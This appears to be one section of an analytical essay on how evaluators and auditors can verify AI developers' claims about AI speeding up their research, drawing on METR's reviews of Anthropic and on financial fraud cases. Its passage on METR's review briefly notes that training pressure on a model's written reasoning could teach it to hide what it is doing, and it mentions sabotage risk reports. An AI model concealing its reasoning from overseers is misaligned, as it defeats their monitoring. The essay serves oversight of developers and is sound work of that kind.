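Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI, rather than extra computing power, is a plausible cause of the increase.

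In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

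The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how uncertain that guess was. Suppose a manufacturer estimates its repair costs at $1.97 million, give or take $500,000, and its lenders may call in a loan if the costs reach $2 million. If the manufacturer tells them only that costs are below $2 million, the statement agrees with its estimate but gives the lenders far too much confidence.

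METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Outsiders know that the wording differed between versions because METR could read both and publish a comparison. An evaluator can repeat this check for every report with little effort.

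### When several metrics help

Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics together, because "different metrics can compensate for each other's weaknesses". This works if the weaknesses are unrelated. For example, staff may report large gains because a new tool is exciting, and headcount may fall because investors have become cautious. These errors have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them in the same quarter.

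Imagine that an evaluator turns five metrics into five estimates of acceleration, each typically wrong by 0.5. The typical error of their average is

0.5 × √(1/5 + 4*r*/5)

where *r* is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

| Correlation between the errors | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

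Five metrics together are more than twice as accurate as one if their errors are unrelated, but no more accurate than one if the errors move together. Coordinated fabrication is the extreme case, because the same people choose all the errors. The five estimates then agree closely, which may make the evaluator more confident in a false result.

Honest errors can also move together. Headcount, capital share, the division of computing power and the time logs all depend on what the developer counts as research, so a company that transfers its product engineers to the research department changes several of these metrics at once. An evaluator should therefore ask for the developer's definition of research before asking for the figures, and find out whether that definition has changed.

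Chan and colleagues were mainly concerned with imperfect measures, not fabricated ones, though they warn that developers may leave out weak test results. They also suggest that outsiders estimate headcount and computing power from public sources. These estimates are more useful against coordinated errors than another metric from the developer, because the developer's mistakes or falsifications would not affect them.

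METR has acknowledged the limits of its own reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic filled in a checklist of assumptions about its models. METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

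METR's follow-up questions did lead to one correction. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. Such pressure could teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic was willing to look for its own mistake, but when METR announced the review, it said that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

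### Reasons to understate and to overstate

A developer may want its figure to look low, because crossing a threshold in its safety policy brings extra duties and a high figure may attract regulators. Chan and colleagues also think researchers might play down AI's role in important decisions to protect their reputations.

Reporting a large speedup can help a developer sell shares and recruit staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. During the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration also supports that call. None of this shows that Anthropic adjusted a figure in either direction.

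The incentives to overstate and to understate don't cancel out, because they apply to different audiences and at different times. An auditor tests for overstatement by asking for the evidence behind a reported item, and for understatement by starting with the evidence and checking that the item appears in the report. To test an AI developer for understatement, an evaluator could get a list of large training runs from the company that rents out the chips and ask which models they produced. Examining only the models on the developer's own list would miss any stronger model left off it.

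In the United States, investors can sue a company over a materially false figure or other statement in the document it files to offer shares, without having to prove that it intended to deceive them. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

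That is compatible with the August report, because three months had passed and the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. But investors would find it harder to prove an expectation false than a staff count or a test score. Liability also deters only people who think they may be caught. WorldCom and HealthSouth filed false accounts with the SEC for years despite the penalties.

### A cross-check from the evaluator's side

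Economists use growth accounting to divide growth into a part that extra inputs explain and a part that they don't. An evaluator can use it as a cross-check, which means testing one reported series against others. Let *P* be this year's rate of progress divided by last year's, *C* the same ratio for research computing power, and *S* the same ratio for research staff. Then

*P* = *A* × *C*^*w* × *S*^(1 − *w*)

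where *w* is the weight of computing power relative to staff. *A* is whatever the inputs leave unexplained. It includes help from AI, but also better ideas, luck and any errors in the other figures.

A hypothetical developer reports that its models are improving 2.4 times as fast as last year, with 2.0 times the research computing power and 1.3 times the staff. It also says AI has made its research about 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If computing power and staff are weighted equally, together they account for a factor of √(2.0 × 1.3), or 1.61. That leaves a factor of 2.4 / 1.61, or 1.49, which is consistent with the claimed 1.5.

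The evaluator then looks for data the developer doesn't control. Cloud providers confirm that the developer rented 3.0 times as much computing power in total. The developer says its customers used most of the increase. Outside testers, who can test only released models, measure a rate of progress 1.6 times last year's.

| Figures used | Progress | Research computing power | Staff | Left unexplained |
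|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the developer | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.49 |
| Research computing power grew as fast as the total | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.22 |
| Progress from released models only | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.99 |
| Both changes | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.81 |

The claimed speedup of 1.5 therefore depends on how much of its computing power the developer used for research and how good its unreleased models are, which only the developer knows. With released models alone, AI might have contributed nothing. The claim could still be true, but an evaluator should check the computing power and the unreleased models.

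To check the first point, the evaluator can use the developer's audited revenue. If customers used most of the extra computing power, sales should have risen too, unless prices fell. To check the second, the evaluator can ask to test the unreleased models or wait for their release. A score that the developer recorded in March should roughly match what outsiders measure in June, if the model and settings are the same.

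The weight *w* is also uncertain. Giving computing power a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5 lowers the figure in the first row of the table from 1.49 to 1.37, and a weight of 0.3 raises it to 1.62. The evaluator should choose a weight before seeing the developer's claim, just as an auditor forms an expectation before looking at the reported figure. The evaluator should also question an acceleration that stays level while computing power and staff change sharply, just as an auditor should question a cost ratio as steady as WorldCom's.

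The next table shows where an evaluator could look for each series, and what would still depend on the developer's word.

| Series | Who else holds related data | What only the developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Cloud providers' bills and electricity suppliers' meter readings | How much went to research |
| Headcount | Tax authorities, through payroll taxes | Who does AI research |
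| Capital share | Cloud providers and tax authorities, for parts of the spending | Which spending counts as research |
| Researchers' time | Nobody | The whole series |
| Staff surveys | Nobody, unless an outsider runs the survey | The wording, the sample and the answers |
| Scores of released models | Independent testers | Nothing essential |
| Scores of unreleased models | Nobody until release | The whole series |

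Outsiders already keep some of these records. Epoch AI, a research group, measures progress from models' scores and prepares the data in four ways to see whether the result depends on the method. METR tests public models itself. Based on these tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A developer can't edit these results, though it decides which models to release and when.

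The evaluator should get cloud bills directly from the cloud provider and tax records directly from the tax authority, just as auditors get confirmations from a client's bank. The developer would usually have to give permission, and a refusal would be informative. Some cloud providers own shares in the AI developers that rent their chips, so they aren't fully independent. Power use is a rougher measure of computing, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

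### Where the comparison with auditing fails

Research has no double-entry books, so a developer that overstates its research speed doesn't have to record a matching false balance. The nearest equivalent is how capable its models should have become at the claimed speed. A developer that claims to have moved twice as fast for a year is claiming two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Outsiders can check whether its best models are that much better only if it releases them. Even then, the check takes time and can't show what caused the improvement.

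Acceleration has no agreed definition. Accounting rules, by contrast, specify when a sale counts as revenue, so two auditors looking at the same invoice should reach similar answers. The figures below all describe Anthropic in 2026.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 12 times | How much faster staff said the best internal model made their own work, in informal polls |
| 8 times | Code added per day by Anthropic's contributors, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
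| More than 2 times | One estimate of how much coding agents raise a researcher's output |
| About 1.9 times | Growth in benchmark scores, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |

All four could be accurate. Writing code is only part of research, so a large gain there produces a smaller gain overall. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, derived the third from the second using standard economic models. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

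The baselines also differ. Anthropic's policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping in 2025, or if that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, the same data would produce different results under the two baselines. A developer can therefore choose a flattering definition without falsifying anything, which would be much harder with revenue.

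Honest estimates of how much AI speeds up research are also far more uncertain than most financial accounts. An evaluator whose estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times could not detect a 12 percent overstatement, which is about how much HealthSouth may have inflated its revenue in 2001. An evaluator who set the threshold for investigation low enough to catch it would have to investigate nearly every honest figure.

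Experts also disagree about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. In a comment added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have had a one-time gain from the same training method. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If both gains came from that method, AI's help with the research would explain less of Anthropic's acceleration. METR also thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it judged that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

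Experiments haven't settled how much AI speeds up individual programmers. METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. In a follow-up, METR (2026) thought developers were probably faster with AI by then, but considered its new data very weak evidence of how much faster. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably measure how long developers spent on tasks when they ran several AI agents at once.

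Unreleased models pose a problem with no close parallel in the eight frauds. An auditor can usually examine a company's assets on the date the accounts describe, but an AI developer may use its strongest models internally for months before anyone outside can test them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also argues that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. The evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore comes partly from scores that outsiders could not reproduce.

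### Evaluators, whistleblowers and auditors

An evaluator who works inside a company for weeks can see how staff produce the figures and ask about anything that looks odd. METR could also tell the public that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Andersen had no access to WorldCom's general ledger and apparently never told the audit committee about this.

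Long contact also creates ties between reviewers and the companies they review. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the conflict. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which puts it in a similar position to a financial auditor who fears losing a client.

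Staff may notice false figures before any evaluator does, but they may keep quiet or complain to people who do nothing, as happened at WorldCom. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over its sabotage report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. Nothing suggests the answer was wrong, but it came from the company itself. An evaluator would learn more if staff could report concerns without going through their employer. Employees who hold shares might still hesitate, since bad news could cost them money.

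An evaluator can check a developer's scores by rerunning a sample of the tests without disclosing in advance which ones, much like an unpredictable inspection. For an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and ran a small number of its own tests. Suppose an evaluator reran 20 of the 212, chosen at random after the developer had handed over the scores. If 20 of the scores were wrong, the evaluator would have about a seven in eight chance of rerunning at least one of them. The evaluator would need access to the model and enough computing power, and the sample would not cover models that the developer had left off the list.

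A tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes to its entries, could prove that a developer had not rewritten old scores, but not that the scores were correct when the developer recorded them. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep their training methods from competitors, so Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the more sensitive metrics only with auditors or selected government officials.

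Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement implements the White House accord on AI, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to measure the companies against. They would be most useful if they tested the companies' figures against data held by third parties. An auditor who only confirmed that a developer had followed its own procedures could repeat Andersen's mistake of relying on controls that management could override.

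The commentator SE Gyges objected in September 2026 that outside evaluators lack independence and authority. The terms of some reviews support the objection about independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms for future work. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text for the summary of the Mythos 5.1 assessment before METR signed off on it.

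METR's record counts against the stronger claim that such evaluators only repeat what the developer wants to hear. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's survey, its wording and the adequacy of its evidence. A company preparing to sell shares would probably have preferred that these criticisms not be published.

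Outside evaluators have less authority over AI developers than financial auditors have over listed companies. METR could not make Anthropic keep the planned check on computing power or publish the redacted evidence. Auditors also depend on their clients for access, but listed companies need an audit opinion, so an auditor who refuses to give one can cause serious trouble. Wirecard collapsed shortly after EY refused to approve its 2019 accounts. An AI developer whose evaluator refuses to endorse its acceleration figures can still publish them and release its next model, unless a regulator, an investor or a contract requires the endorsement.
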